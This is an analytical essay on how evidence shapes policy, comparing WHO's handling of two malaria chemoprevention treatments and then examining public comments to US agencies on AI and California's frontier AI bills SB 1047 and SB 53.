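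D'Souza interviewed 29 of these people in 2014 and 2015. They came from WHO, its advisory committees, the research institutions that ran the trials, and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, which paid for many of the trials.

D'Souza and Parkhurst sorted the answers by credibility, salience and legitimacy, and used a distinction from Parkhurst's earlier work between good evidence and the good use of evidence. Good evidence is scientifically sound and suits the decision, so it covers credibility and salience. Good use of evidence is about legitimacy, which Parkhurst divides into three parts: whether the people who decide have the public's authority to do so, whether those affected accept the process, and whether the decision serves the public as intended. Either can occur without the other. For example, a committee could make good use of poor evidence by examining it openly and rejecting it.

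### The treatments and their trials

In preventive treatment of infants, health workers give babies a full dose of the drug sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine at routine vaccination visits, usually at about 10 weeks, 14 weeks and 9 months. They treat every baby, infected or not, to clear any parasites and prevent new infections for a while.

In seasonal treatment, children under five get the same drug plus a second one, amodiaquine, once a month for up to four months. This treatment is meant for the parts of West and Central Africa where most malaria occurs during the rainy season.

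Researchers measured how far each treatment reduced malaria episodes compared with a control group. The first trial of infant treatment, in Tanzania, found a 59 percent reduction in 2001, but the pooled figure from six trials was only 30 percent. The first trial of seasonal treatment, in Senegal, found an 86 percent reduction in 2006, and the pooled figure was 75 percent.

The fall from 59 to 30 percent probably wasn't chance. *Brokering the boundary between science and advocacy* (Oliveira Cruz and Walt, 2013) reports reductions of 21 to 32 percent in the five later trials in the pool. In three of them, the whole 95 percent confidence interval lay below that of the first trial. The pool left out a trial in northern Tanzania which, according to *Combining malaria vaccination with chemoprevention*, showed no effect because the local parasites were highly resistant to the drug.

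D'Souza and Parkhurst point out that inconsistent results need not mean poor science. The infant trials took place all over sub-Saharan Africa, in places with very different patterns of malaria, and the seasonal trials in a narrow band of West Africa with similar rainy seasons. One committee member told D'Souza that the infant trials met the standards for drug approval and that the seasonal trials probably did not, but that nobody questioned the seasonal trials because the effect was so large.

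D'Souza and Parkhurst are less convincing when they say the infant treatment gives similar protection to other malaria measures. Their main example is insecticide-treated bed nets, which reduce malaria in children by 55 percent. The infant treatment's protection is closer to the 35 percent they give for preventive measures in pregnancy.

The seasonal evidence was also more salient. The trials took place where governments would use the treatment, so the experts had little doubt that the results would apply there. Critics of the infant treatment called it "the wrong drug… at the wrong time", because resistance was spreading and vaccination visits might not coincide with the malaria season. The infant treatment had one practical advantage, since clinics already vaccinated babies, whereas seasonal treatment had no delivery system of its own. Some interviewees saw that as a strength because each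 country could choose its own method, though they may have been looking for reasons to praise a treatment they already liked.

### A consortium with a deadline

In 2003, researchers from the first infant trial formed a consortium with researchers from several other institutions and staff of WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's fund, with $28 million from the Gates Foundation. In their funding proposal, they said they would settle the remaining scientific questions and move the treatment "into policy and practice" by the end of 2008. They also predicted that they would have enough evidence for a WHO recommendation by the end of 2005.

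*Evidence use for global health policy development* (D'Souza, 2018), the doctoral thesis behind the paper, reports that the consortium's slides often marked the 2005 date with a green arrow. Members called it the "green line". One interviewee thought the consortium's biggest mistake was assuming that the data would support going ahead.

The consortium also had a "Policy Platform" inside WHO's malaria programme, which prepared the trial evidence for WHO's committees. This gave the consortium a presence in the organisation that would judge its work. The researchers had tied their own success to a particular answer, and their funder was a member of the consortium.

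WHO's expert group on malaria drugs first met to consider the infant treatment in October 2006. It reviewed 11 studies, some unpublished, and recommended the treatment where the drug still worked, provided countries monitored it closely. A second committee endorsed the recommendation in December. A third was due to meet in May 2007, but WHO cancelled the meeting after two trials in Ghana reported possible severe skin reactions and a rise in anaemia after treatment stopped. In October 2007 the expert group met again and withdrew its recommendation, which WHO had not yet issued to governments. The group cited safety, drug resistance, and uncertainty about the best dose and the effect on anaemia and severe malaria.

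Many in the consortium thought the process had stalled. In mid-2007 the Gates Foundation had asked the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, for an independent review. The institute reported in July 2008 that the treatment was safe and "worthy of further investment". It also advised the consortium to get an independent audit of its pooled data, so it hadn't simply approved the work of the foundation's grantees. But several interviewees thought the review was irritating at best and undermined WHO at worst. Interviewees from both WHO and the foundation doubted that it had affected WHO's decision.

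The director of WHO's malaria programme, Arata Kochi, was angrier. In a memo that reached the *New York Times* in 2008, he complained that the foundation's growing dominance was stifling other views and that leading malaria researchers were "locked up in a cartel". He retired early. In April 2009 the expert group recommended the infant treatment again, for areas with moderate to high transmission, and WHO formally recommended it in 2010.

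### What each side thought unfair

Interviewees from every group, including the researchers and the funder, thought that advocacy had damaged the consortium's standing. One said that when people seem to be selling something, others start to suspect their data and ask whether their trial designs could detect harmful reactions. Doubts about the researchers' motives led people to question the safety results, although the results had not changed.

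Some consortium members defended advocacy. One, a physician, told Oliveira Cruz and Walt that doctors learn to do no harm, but that doing nothing can also do harm. That was a serious argument when malaria was killing many young African children and doctors had few ways to prevent it. Other members thought that researchers should publish their results, present them to health ministries, and leave campaigning to others. Some also worried that scientists who depended on Gates money for other projects would not speak freely.

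WHO's membership of the consortium also caused trouble. WHO later decided that it should not have joined, which made one interviewee indignant. After working at WHO, the interviewee came to agree. They now thought that staff of the organisation that will be "judge and jury" could advise researchers on what evidence it needs, but should not belong to their group.

The consortium's members, in turn, complained to Oliveira Cruz and Walt that WHO's review was opaque, that some reviewers were unsuitable, and that the director had too much influence and seemed to doubt the treatment. One of D'Souza's interviewees called the process "a bit cloak and dagger". Several interviewees from developing countries, however, sympathised with WHO's caution. They were closer than either side to the governments that would have to use the treatment. The consortium funded Oliveira Cruz and Walt's study, but they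 freely report criticism of the consortium.

### The seasonal process and the new committee

The researchers who studied seasonal treatment did not form an official consortium or announce a date for a recommendation. In 2008 they met informally with WHO and managers of national malaria programmes to find out which questions still needed answers, and large studies followed in 2009. Experts checked the evidence from time to time. In May 2011 the expert group on malaria drugs needed only one formal meeting to recommend the treatment unanimously. A new committee reviewed the recommendation in February 2012, and WHO issued it in March.

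| Step | Infant treatment | Seasonal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First trial published | 2001 | 2006 |
| Expert group first recommends it | October 2006 | May 2011 |
| Expert group withdraws its recommendation | October 2007 | – |
| Expert group recommends it again | April 2009 | – |
| WHO issues the recommendation | 2010 | March 2012 |

D'Souza and Parkhurst count eight years from first trial to recommendation for the infant treatment and six for the seasonal treatment, but they use different endpoints. The infant count ends at the expert group's decision and the seasonal count at WHO's formal recommendation. With the same endpoint for both, the infant process took three years longer (eight years against five to the expert group's decision, or nine against six to WHO's formal recommendation). However, the expert group first recommended each treatment about five years after its first trial.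 The infant process fell behind only after October 2006, so an explanation of the delay has to begin with events after that date.

WHO designed the new Malaria Policy Advisory Committee partly in response to the dispute over the infant treatment. *Strengthening the policy setting process for global malaria control and elimination* (D'Souza and Newman, 2012) describes how WHO invited nominations publicly and an independent panel chose 15 members from 100 applicants. Members declare their interests. They discuss most of the evidence in open session but write their recommendations in private, to protect themselves from pressure, and WHO publishes the results within two months. Interviewees liked knowing who was on the committee and what would happen next.

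Many of the connections that had caused trouble in the infant case were also present in the seasonal case. The Gates Foundation paid for many of the seasonal trials and for the reform that produced the new committee. WHO's new malaria director, Robert Newman, had belonged to the infant consortium. WHO staff worked closely with the seasonal researchers as they assembled their evidence, which interviewees saw as helpful. Shared funding and regular contact therefore don't seem to have been enough to make a process look unfair. Interviewees objected more to researchers campaigning for a result and to WHO joining a group whose work it would judge.

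### How much legitimacy can explain

D'Souza and Parkhurst conclude that technically good evidence was not enough even for a committee of scientists, who also wanted relevant evidence and a fair process. They suggest only that advocacy and mistrust might have contributed to the infant treatment's problems. In the thesis, D'Souza calls the two processes "not directly comparable". They differed in the size of the effect, the safety record, the region, the director and the committees, as well as in how the researchers behaved. Two cases are too few to separate these influences.

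The interviews took place after interviewees knew that seasonal treatment had succeeded, and years after the infant dispute, so they may have remembered the successful process as fairer than it seemed at the time. D'Souza had helped to set up the new committee, served as rapporteur at its first meeting, and worked at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, which employed many of the researchers in both cases. These ties gave D'Souza unusual access, but also a stake in the reform's reputation.

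The order of events suggests legitimacy did not cause the 2007 reversal. The consortium had announced its deadline in 2003, and its Policy Platform was already working inside WHO when the expert group recommended the treatment in 2006. The safety evidence changed after that. At the first review, 5 of 3,967 treated infants had had severe skin reactions, compared with 1 of 3,988 given a placebo. If the drug made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in five, so these numbers alone were weak evidence of harm. Then researchers reported four more cases. Later investigations found that these were probably not the dangerous condition doctors had feared, but the expert group couldn't know that in 2007, and the drug was for healthy babies.

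Some of the technical doubts also predated the dispute. O'Meara, Breman and McKenzie (2005) warned in *The promise and potential challenges of intermittent preventive treatment for malaria in infants* that illness might rebound after treatment and that resistance might spread.

The new committee also cannot be the reason seasonal treatment did well with the experts. The expert group made the main scientific judgement in May 2011, when it unanimously recommended the treatment, and WHO did not appoint the committee's members until November. The committee may still have made the final step quicker and more pleasant.

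Legitimacy may still explain part of why the two treatments were received differently. Both used sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, and both lacked long-term data on rebound. Yet people treated drug resistance as a reason to wait in the infant case and as a reason to hurry in the seasonal case, before the drug stopped working in West Africa. Regional differences in resistance and the seasonal treatment's larger benefit could justify the different responses, but trust in the researchers may also have helped. WHO had also recommended preventive treatment in pregnancy by 2000 on very limited evidence, so modest results had not always kept it from recommending a treatment.

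Legitimacy most plausibly helps explain the delay after October 2007. The expert group had asked for another review in 2008, but the group did not meet until April 2009, after Kochi had left and an acting director had agreed to the meeting. Mistrust between WHO and the consortium could account for some of those eighteen months. New safety data, UNICEF's pilot studies and two further trials were also available by then, so part of the wait may have been useful. Legitimacy might explain the bitterness and perhaps a year of the delay, but probably not much more.

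Countries' later choices also suggest that the size of the benefit mattered. *Making the most of malaria chemoprevention* cites a 2022 WHO report that almost 45 million children had received seasonal treatment, while only one country, Sierra Leone, had adopted the infant treatment. Most health ministries had little part in the dispute in Geneva, so it is unlikely to have put them off the infant treatment directly. D'Souza thinks it may have done so indirectly, by discouraging local supporters.

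The case is a problem for a strict version of the threshold claim, because WHO recommended the infant treatment even though people on both sides had called the process unfair. The claim could still hold if Kochi's departure convinced the people who mattered that the process was fair enough, but nobody measured their opinions before and after he left.

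## What evidence people send to United States agencies about AI

Unlike the World Health Organization's malaria experts, who took most of their evidence from a few research groups, a United States federal agency that writes a rule usually has to accept evidence from anyone. Under the normal procedure, called notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments or holds hearings, and must consider what people say before it issues a final rule. Most agencies post the proposal and the comments in a public file called a docket.

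Courts have also required agencies to respond to comments. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that this duty makes agencies' decisions more careful and better informed and promotes public trust in them. If so, it should help with both credibility and legitimacy. People also send evidence because data and studies in the record can later support a court challenge to the agency's decision, as Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) explain in *Rulemaking in the Shade*. Agencies sometimes issue a final rule without notice. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group, notes that the public then usually has no chance to comment.

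An agency can also publish a request for information, which asks questions about a subject before the agency has proposed anything. The answers can change how officials see the problem, though there is no rule text yet for them to change. Making the answers salient is harder, because respondents have to guess what the agency will eventually decide.

Openness can lead to what Wendy Wagner calls information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) argues that Congress and the courts have failed to make anyone filter what enters the record, so participants have reason to send too much. Frontier developers seem well placed to gain control this way because they know the most about their own models.

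### Counting the citations

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of information capture in what people had told agencies about AI. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for AI terms and kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies. All 40 dockets were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

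The dockets held 13,698 comments. The team dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of them from individuals, because earlier research suggested that such comments have little substance. They also removed supplementary attachments and near-identical comments from mass campaigns. That left 2,664 comments. The paper's model of evidence types covers only 26 of the 40 dockets. The other 14 may have had no comments left after filtering, but the paper gives no reason for their absence.

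The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to extract every hyperlink, footnote and reference, along with the sentence it supported. They checked its output against comments they had marked up by hand. The model found about 90 percent of the citing sentences and a little over 80 percent of the links and references, and nearly a fifth of what it returned did not match the hand-marked version. These errors would distort a comparison between groups only if the model was more accurate with one group's way of citing than another's.

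The team then sorted 26,540 citations into four types, mostly by matching web addresses and legal formats and looking up papers in academic databases. Websites made up 54 percent, research articles 20 percent, government documents 19 percent and legal sources 6 percent. The team also sorted the commenters into six types, using standard industry codes for the organisations.

Longer comments cite more, so raw counts could make a long-winded group look well informed. Tran and colleagues therefore estimated the number of citations with a model of roughly this form:

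log(expected citations) = constant + commenter type + 1.26 × log(words ÷ typical number of words) + organisation + docket

The last two terms account for organisations that habitually cite a lot and dockets that attract more citations. The 1.26 means that doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4. The commenter-type term gives the difference between groups for comments of equal length. The table's last column is each ratio multiplied by 4.0, the number of citations the model predicts for a company.

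| Commenter | Citations relative to a company (95% interval) | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 (0.48–0.79) | 2.5 |
| Company | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade group or coalition | 1.67 (1.33–2.08) | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 (1.29–3.59) | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 (1.83–2.95) | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 (1.74–3.32) | 9.6 |

Universities differed most from companies in their use of research articles, which they cited at about eight times the rate. Trade groups cited more law and more government documents than companies did, but not significantly more research. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which firms rely on informal sources while their trade associations argue in the legal terms agencies use. If that is right, looking at companies alone understates how much evidence industry supplies.

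Two claims in the paper's discussion are stronger than its tables support. The first is that government commenters cite laws at more than three times the rate of companies. The estimate is 2.84 times, with an interval from 0.94 to 8.55, so there may be no difference. The second is that companies cite significantly less of every type of evidence than every other group except individuals, but universities did not differ significantly from companies on websites, government documents or legal sources.

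### Whether this rules out information capture

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means to information capture. They show that companies cite less at a given length, which is some evidence against it. But Wagner was worried about volume. A company trying to overwhelm an agency would send long documents, and adjusting for length removes that effect from the comparison. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research finding that organised interests sent massive comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. Some of that material might be in the attachments that Tran and colleagues excluded.

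A comment can also provide technical information without citing anything. A developer could report its own test results in the body of a comment, and an official might learn more from those results than from forty references. A system card on a developer's website would normally count as a website, as would a news story or a blog post. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know what the websites contain.

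The category "company" covers every business that sent a long enough comment, not just frontier developers. It includes 709 comments, so a few developers could behave quite differently from the rest without much effect on the average.

Organisations of all types cited 3,812 research works. Companies cited 748 of these, about a fifth, and trade groups cited another 443. Universities and civil society organisations together cited nearly two-thirds. This is somewhat reassuring, because an official who read only the cited research would be reading mainly work chosen by organisations outside industry, though industry may have written some of the papers that others chose.

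### Preprints and "gold standard" science

Of the 4,451 citations to research articles whose status the team determined, 41.9 percent were to preprints, which are papers made public before peer review. The team recorded each paper's status on the day of the comment, because that was the version available to officials. The share of preprints ranged from 26 percent for trade groups to 51 percent for civil society, but the differences were no longer statistically significant once the team accounted for comment length and the habits of particular organisations. By the time of the study, 401 of the 921 different preprints (43.5 percent) had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. More may still appear in one, because many were recent.

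Peer review is one of the few signs of credibility that an official who can't assess a paper's methods can easily look up. It doesn't make a paper right, and Tran and colleagues don't treat it as a measure of quality. Commenters who cite preprints give up some credibility in exchange for salience, since a reviewed paper about last year's model may be of little help with a rule about this year's.

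Tran and colleagues say that their figure of 41.9 percent closely matches one from Suh and Byrne (2025), who they report found that citation of preprints in AI policy documents rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 40 percent in 2024. The match may be a coincidence, because the two figures may measure different things. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025), a closely related study, counted academic publications about AI and policy rather than government documents. Of 6,252 such publications in the United States, 2,363 (38 percent) cited at least one preprint. A publication with one preprint among sixty references counts as much in that figure as one with fifty. If Suh and Byrne counted the same way, their 40 percent is a share of publications, while the 41.9 percent is a share of citations.

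The federal government's standard for evidence has changed too. In 2021 a Biden administration memorandum committed agencies to making decisions "guided by the best available science and data". President Trump withdrew the memorandum in January 2025 and in May signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which Tran and colleagues describe as directing agencies to rely on science that is reproducible and transparent. A preprint can meet that standard if it comes with its data and code, but a developer's test of a model that outsiders can't fully examine would have more trouble meeting it. If an agency applied the order strictly, it might have to set aside much of the most salient evidence about AI. It could also apply the order selectively to reject studies it disliked.

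### Who cites their own work

The researchers expected companies to cite themselves more than other commenters do, because Lauber and colleagues (2021) had found this in food industry submissions on public health. The researchers counted a self-citation whenever a comment cited the commenter's own website or a paper with an author from the same organisation. About half of the companies' comments contained a self-citation, but this rate did not differ reliably from that of any other group.

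Self-citation was concentrated in a small group of organisations. Of 779 commenters, 38 made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8 percent), or about 55 each. The other commenters that cited themselves did so roughly four times each. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 companies, 9 universities and 6 trade groups. Some of them may comment often and at length, but how much organisations cited themselves still varied widely after adjustment for comment length and total citations.

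Most of these self-citations were to web pages. For research works alone, the picture is different:

| Commenter | Research works cited | Own works | Share that were own | Own works that were preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 748 | 117 | 15.6% | 75 (64.1%) |
| Government body | 173 | 27 | 15.6% | 5 (18.5%) |
| Civil society organisation | 1,302 | 179 | 13.7% | 87 (48.6%) |
| Trade group or coalition | 443 | 7 | 1.6% | 2 (28.6%) |
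| University | 1,146 | 462 | 40.3% | 178 (38.5%) |

The paper's discussion says business commenters "most often refer to their own research" and suggests this may be a form of information capture. But in the table, universities cited their own research more than two and a half times as often as companies did. The sentence may misstate the narrower finding that when companies cite their own research, they mostly cite preprints.

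Even that finding is less damning than it sounds, because self-cited, unreviewed preprints made up a smaller share of the research cited by companies (75 of 748 works, or 10 percent) than of the research cited by universities (178 of 1,146, or 16 percent). The 64.1 percent also comes from only 117 self-citations, and a handful of companies could have supplied most of them. Tran and colleagues present the result as exploratory.

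The comparison probably understates self-citation by trade groups and overstates it by universities. A law professor counts as citing herself if she cites a paper by an engineer at her university whom she has never met. Self-citation does not include a trade group citing a paper by one of its member companies, or a professor citing company-funded research whose authors work elsewhere. Author affiliations therefore show only part of the overlap between those who produce evidence and those whom agencies would regulate.

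Tobacco researchers have looked harder for these industry connections. Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore (2014), in *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, traced the industry ties of 74 pieces of evidence that tobacco companies had cited to the British government, and judged its quality poor. Hardie, McCool and Freeman (2022), in *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations*, checked for tobacco industry connections in evidence sent to New Zealand's parliament about e-cigarettes. According to Tran and colleagues, Hemmerich and colleagues (2017) found that opponents of American tobacco rules relied more than supporters on sources that had conflicts of interest or had not gone through peer review. The AI study doesn't show whether the same is true of AI, because it sorted commenters by type of organisation and not by whether they supported regulation.

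### Advocates and honest brokers

Tran and colleagues interpret their results with a typology from Roger Pielke's book *The Honest Broker* (2007). In their summary, an issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choice to a preferred policy, while an honest broker uses varied evidence to widen the options. They also mention the science arbiter, who answers factual questions that policymakers need settled.

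They conclude that civil society organisations act as honest brokers, because these organisations cite every type of evidence heavily, and that universities and government bodies are closer to science arbiters. They see "clear evidence" that companies are issue advocates, because companies cite little evidence, and most of what they cite is websites.

Citation counts can't show whether a commenter is advocating one policy or fairly describing several. A campaign group could cite court cases, government reports, journal articles and news stories, all in support of banning one product, while a company could fairly describe four ways to regulate its product and cite almost nothing. The paper says that its data do not record which options a comment endorses, and elsewhere describes civil society groups as drawing on whatever sources support their position, which sounds like advocacy. To tell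 the two roles apart, someone would have to read the comments and record how many policies each one takes seriously and whether it cites evidence against the one it favours.

The labels also matter for legitimacy. If officials saw civil society groups as brokers and companies as advocates, they might trust a one-sided comment from a civil society group and discount a balanced one from a company. Tran and colleagues partly qualify the labels when they discuss self-citation, suggesting that the roles may belong to particular organisations more than to sectors.

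### What agencies do with comments

All of this concerns the evidence people send to agencies. Tran and colleagues could not measure its effect on officials, because many of the AI dockets have not led to a regulation. Researchers have learned how officials use evidence from studying subjects other than AI.

Tran and colleagues report that Alexander Love (2026) analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it did not change the rule's binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. If Love is right, a citation often shows only that the agency wanted a court to know it had read the comment. Even where an agency did change the text, it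 may have done so for reasons other than the comment.

Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes more than half the time when a comment asked only for clearer language, but significantly less often when it asked for a change in policy. They replied at length to comments about a rule's legal foundation but rarely changed the policy in response. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, found that agencies usually respond to mass comment campaigns, but that the campaigns have little consistent connection with the content of the final rules.

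In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulators, which Tran and colleagues attribute to Topazian and colleagues (2024), respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. The EPA also advises commenters to support their claims with scientific evidence and technical information. The former regulators may be sincere, but Love could still be right, because ignoring a comment with good data could also hurt an agency in court. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, similarly found that the Securities and Exchange Commission responded more to high-quality comments from members of Congress than to comments from powerful members. He measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited the comment, so Love's caution applies to this finding too.

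The former regulators' answer also differs from what the AI study measured, because they valued data and recommendations, which a company can supply without citing anyone. Tran and colleagues review research by Susan Webb Yackee and others that finds well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules, although earlier studies had found little sign of this. If companies also have the most influence on AI rules, it isn't because they cite the most evidence.

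*Public Comments’ Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, by Costa, Desmarais and Hird, studies agencies' use of evidence more directly, by checking whether the research the EPA cited in its analysis of a major rule changed after the public had commented. Researchers could do the same for AI once agencies have issued enough final rules, though an agency might add a reference only to justify a decision it had already made.

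### Different evidence for different parties

Congress decides how much power agencies have over AI, and its members do not all rely on the same research. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones.

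Only 5 to 6 percent of the science was cited by both parties. The figure is low partly because a paper cited only once can't be cited by both. The researchers therefore estimated how much overlap there would be if citations had nothing to do with party, keeping each party's and each paper's total the same, and got 12 to 13 percent. Among papers cited at least twice in Congress, the actual overlap was 31 percent and the expected overlap was 59 percent.

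The parties also care about different issues, but that doesn't explain all of the gap. Furnas and colleagues matched documents with nearly identical titles and still found little overlap in what they cited. Two think tank papers on the minimum wage, one from each side, cited 62 studies between them and had only one in common. The left-of-centre paper mostly cited work on who gains and loses income, while the other cited almost entirely work on jobs. Even if both cited sound research, a legislator could have learned very different things from each.

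These figures cover Congress and think tanks, not agencies, and all policy subjects, not just AI. The committee documents also include witnesses' prepared statements, so some of the difference between the parties may come from which witnesses each invites. Still, the figures suggest that evidence one party finds credible and salient may not even reach the other.

Much evidence reaches officials second-hand. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) examined 81,163 policy documents that American government organisations had cited from think tanks, other government bodies and international organisations. About 60 percent of the documents cited no science. Congressional committees tended to cite think tanks that shared the majority party's leanings. A committee report could therefore repeat a result from a developer's preprint by way of a think tank's report, and a legislator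 reading the committee report might never learn which company produced the result.

### Outside the docket

Comments are the easiest part of this process for researchers to see. Companies also lobby, meet officials privately, testify to Congress and talk to the press, and Tran and colleagues think the AI industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in several of these activities. The Union of Concerned Scientists complains in *Public Participation in Rulemaking at Federal Agencies* (2020) that interest groups often have great influence over a rule before the public knows the agency is considering one. Officials may therefore have settled which questions the rule will address before a university sends its comment.

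Private channels may also explain companies' sparse citations, which Tran and colleagues think conflict with the companies' calls for evidence-based policy. A developer that can show officials confidential test results in a meeting has less need to put references in a public comment, and may have commercial reasons not to. The officials might find those results credible and salient. Other commenters could not check or answer results they never saw, and would have good grounds to call the process unfair if they found out.

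## California's frontier AI law and the demand for evidence

Many of the federal dockets on AI have not led to a rule, but California's legislature passed bills on frontier AI in both 2024 and 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, partly because he thought it lacked a basis in empirical evidence. He asked a group of academics for a report, and a year after the veto he signed a narrower bill, SB 53. Meanwhile, researchers, including several of the governor's advisers, argued about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI.

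### The first bill and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took very large amounts of computing power and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write, publish and follow a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that they would have needed a way to turn off models they controlled. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

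The Senate first approved the bill 32 to 1. According to Bustamante, Wiener then amended it substantially in response to industry advice, dropping a proposed new state regulator and a penalty for perjury. The amended bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

Opponents said the danger was hypothetical. Casper and colleagues quote a letter to Newsom from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California, who saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties or create weapons. They also feared for American competitiveness. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's position as the global AI hub at tremendous risk. Senator Scott Wiener's side relied on expert opinion and developers' statements. His office responded to the veto by pointing out that the companies themselves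 acknowledged real and rapidly increasing risks, and that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill.

Both sides relied on forecasts, because nobody could point to a catastrophe caused by a frontier model or to innovation lost to a law that had never been in force. But only the forecasts of harm from AI were criticized as speculative.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He objected more specifically to the bill's scope, writing that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was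 being used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom did not say what a trajectory analysis should contain or what result would have persuaded him to sign. He also cited no evidence that small models were as dangerous as large ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, found the governor's call for safety protocols hard to reconcile with rejecting a bill whose main effect was to require them. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The message is consistent both with Newsom sincerely wanting better evidence and with his citing its absence to justify a choice he had made for economic reasons.

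### What the working group produced

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others, who would produce an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks (quoted in Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Li, of Stanford University, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft report in March 2025. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), lists 23 authors and was published in June.

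They summarised an international scientific assessment of AI risks, reviewed what had changed since the veto, and compared AI with earlier technologies. They did not carry out a trajectory analysis in the sense of projecting capabilities from data. They also rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence, and included simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons in their definition. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage. This answered Lofgren's complaint more than it answered Newsom's request.

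The evidence since the veto came largely from developers. In February 2025 Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It added those safeguards in May because it could not rule out the need for them. OpenAI reported in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google said one of its models had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks.

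The companies that SB 1047 would have regulated supplied much of the evidence that its opponents had found missing. Their statements are somewhat more believable because they go against the companies' interest in avoiding regulation, although warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its abilities. Most of the statements were the companies' judgements about their own tests.

Bommasani and colleagues took their main lessons from three histories. Early internet designers left security flaws that later engineers struggled to remove. Tobacco companies found in their own research that smoking was harmful and paid for public statements emphasising doubt. Oil companies modelled global warming fairly accurately, then told the public it was uncertain. The group said it was not suggesting that AI companies had the same motives. It concluded that governments should "trust but verify",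 drawing on developers' expertise while making sure that others can check their claims.

The group's choice of histories favours early action, because in all three a danger that insiders had seen turned out to be real. The group added shorter examples of rules that worked well, for pesticides, buildings and seat belts, but none in which a government acted early against a danger that never appeared. Some commenters on the draft asked for a different mix of cases, and others objected that AI companies already publish more about safety than tobacco or oil companies did.

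### How the report rates on the three qualities

The authors' standing gave the report a good deal of credibility by proxy. They came from leading universities and a well-known policy institute, and named 24 reviewers of the draft. The reviewers ranged from Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of extreme risks from AI, to Arvind Narayanan, who thinks nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of the most extreme ones.

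The report's method was weaker than its authors' reputations would suggest. It explains only in general terms how the historical cases were chosen, and does not report a systematic search of the research on AI risks. Its main evidence that developers disclose too little is the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave major developers an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects after release. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, was also the first author of the index, so the index is not independent confirmation, though that doesn't make its scores wrong.

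Salience was the report's greatest strength. The governor, who could veto the next bill, had asked for it, and the final version came out less than three months before the legislature's last vote on SB 53. The report did not argue for or against any particular bill. This made it less useful to legislators deciding what to write, but let both supporters and opponents of regulation cite it.

The report's legitimacy is harder to judge. The working group put the draft online with a feedback form and gave people three weeks to respond. It received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final version summarises the criticisms and lists the changes the group made. But the group did not publish the submissions, so outsiders can check the summary only against those that respondents released themselves, such as the AI Alliance's *Feedback on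 the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. Sixty submissions is also a small number for a state of nearly 40 million people, and the form asked about "scientific consensus" and "frontier AI governance", which suggests that the group mainly expected experts to reply.

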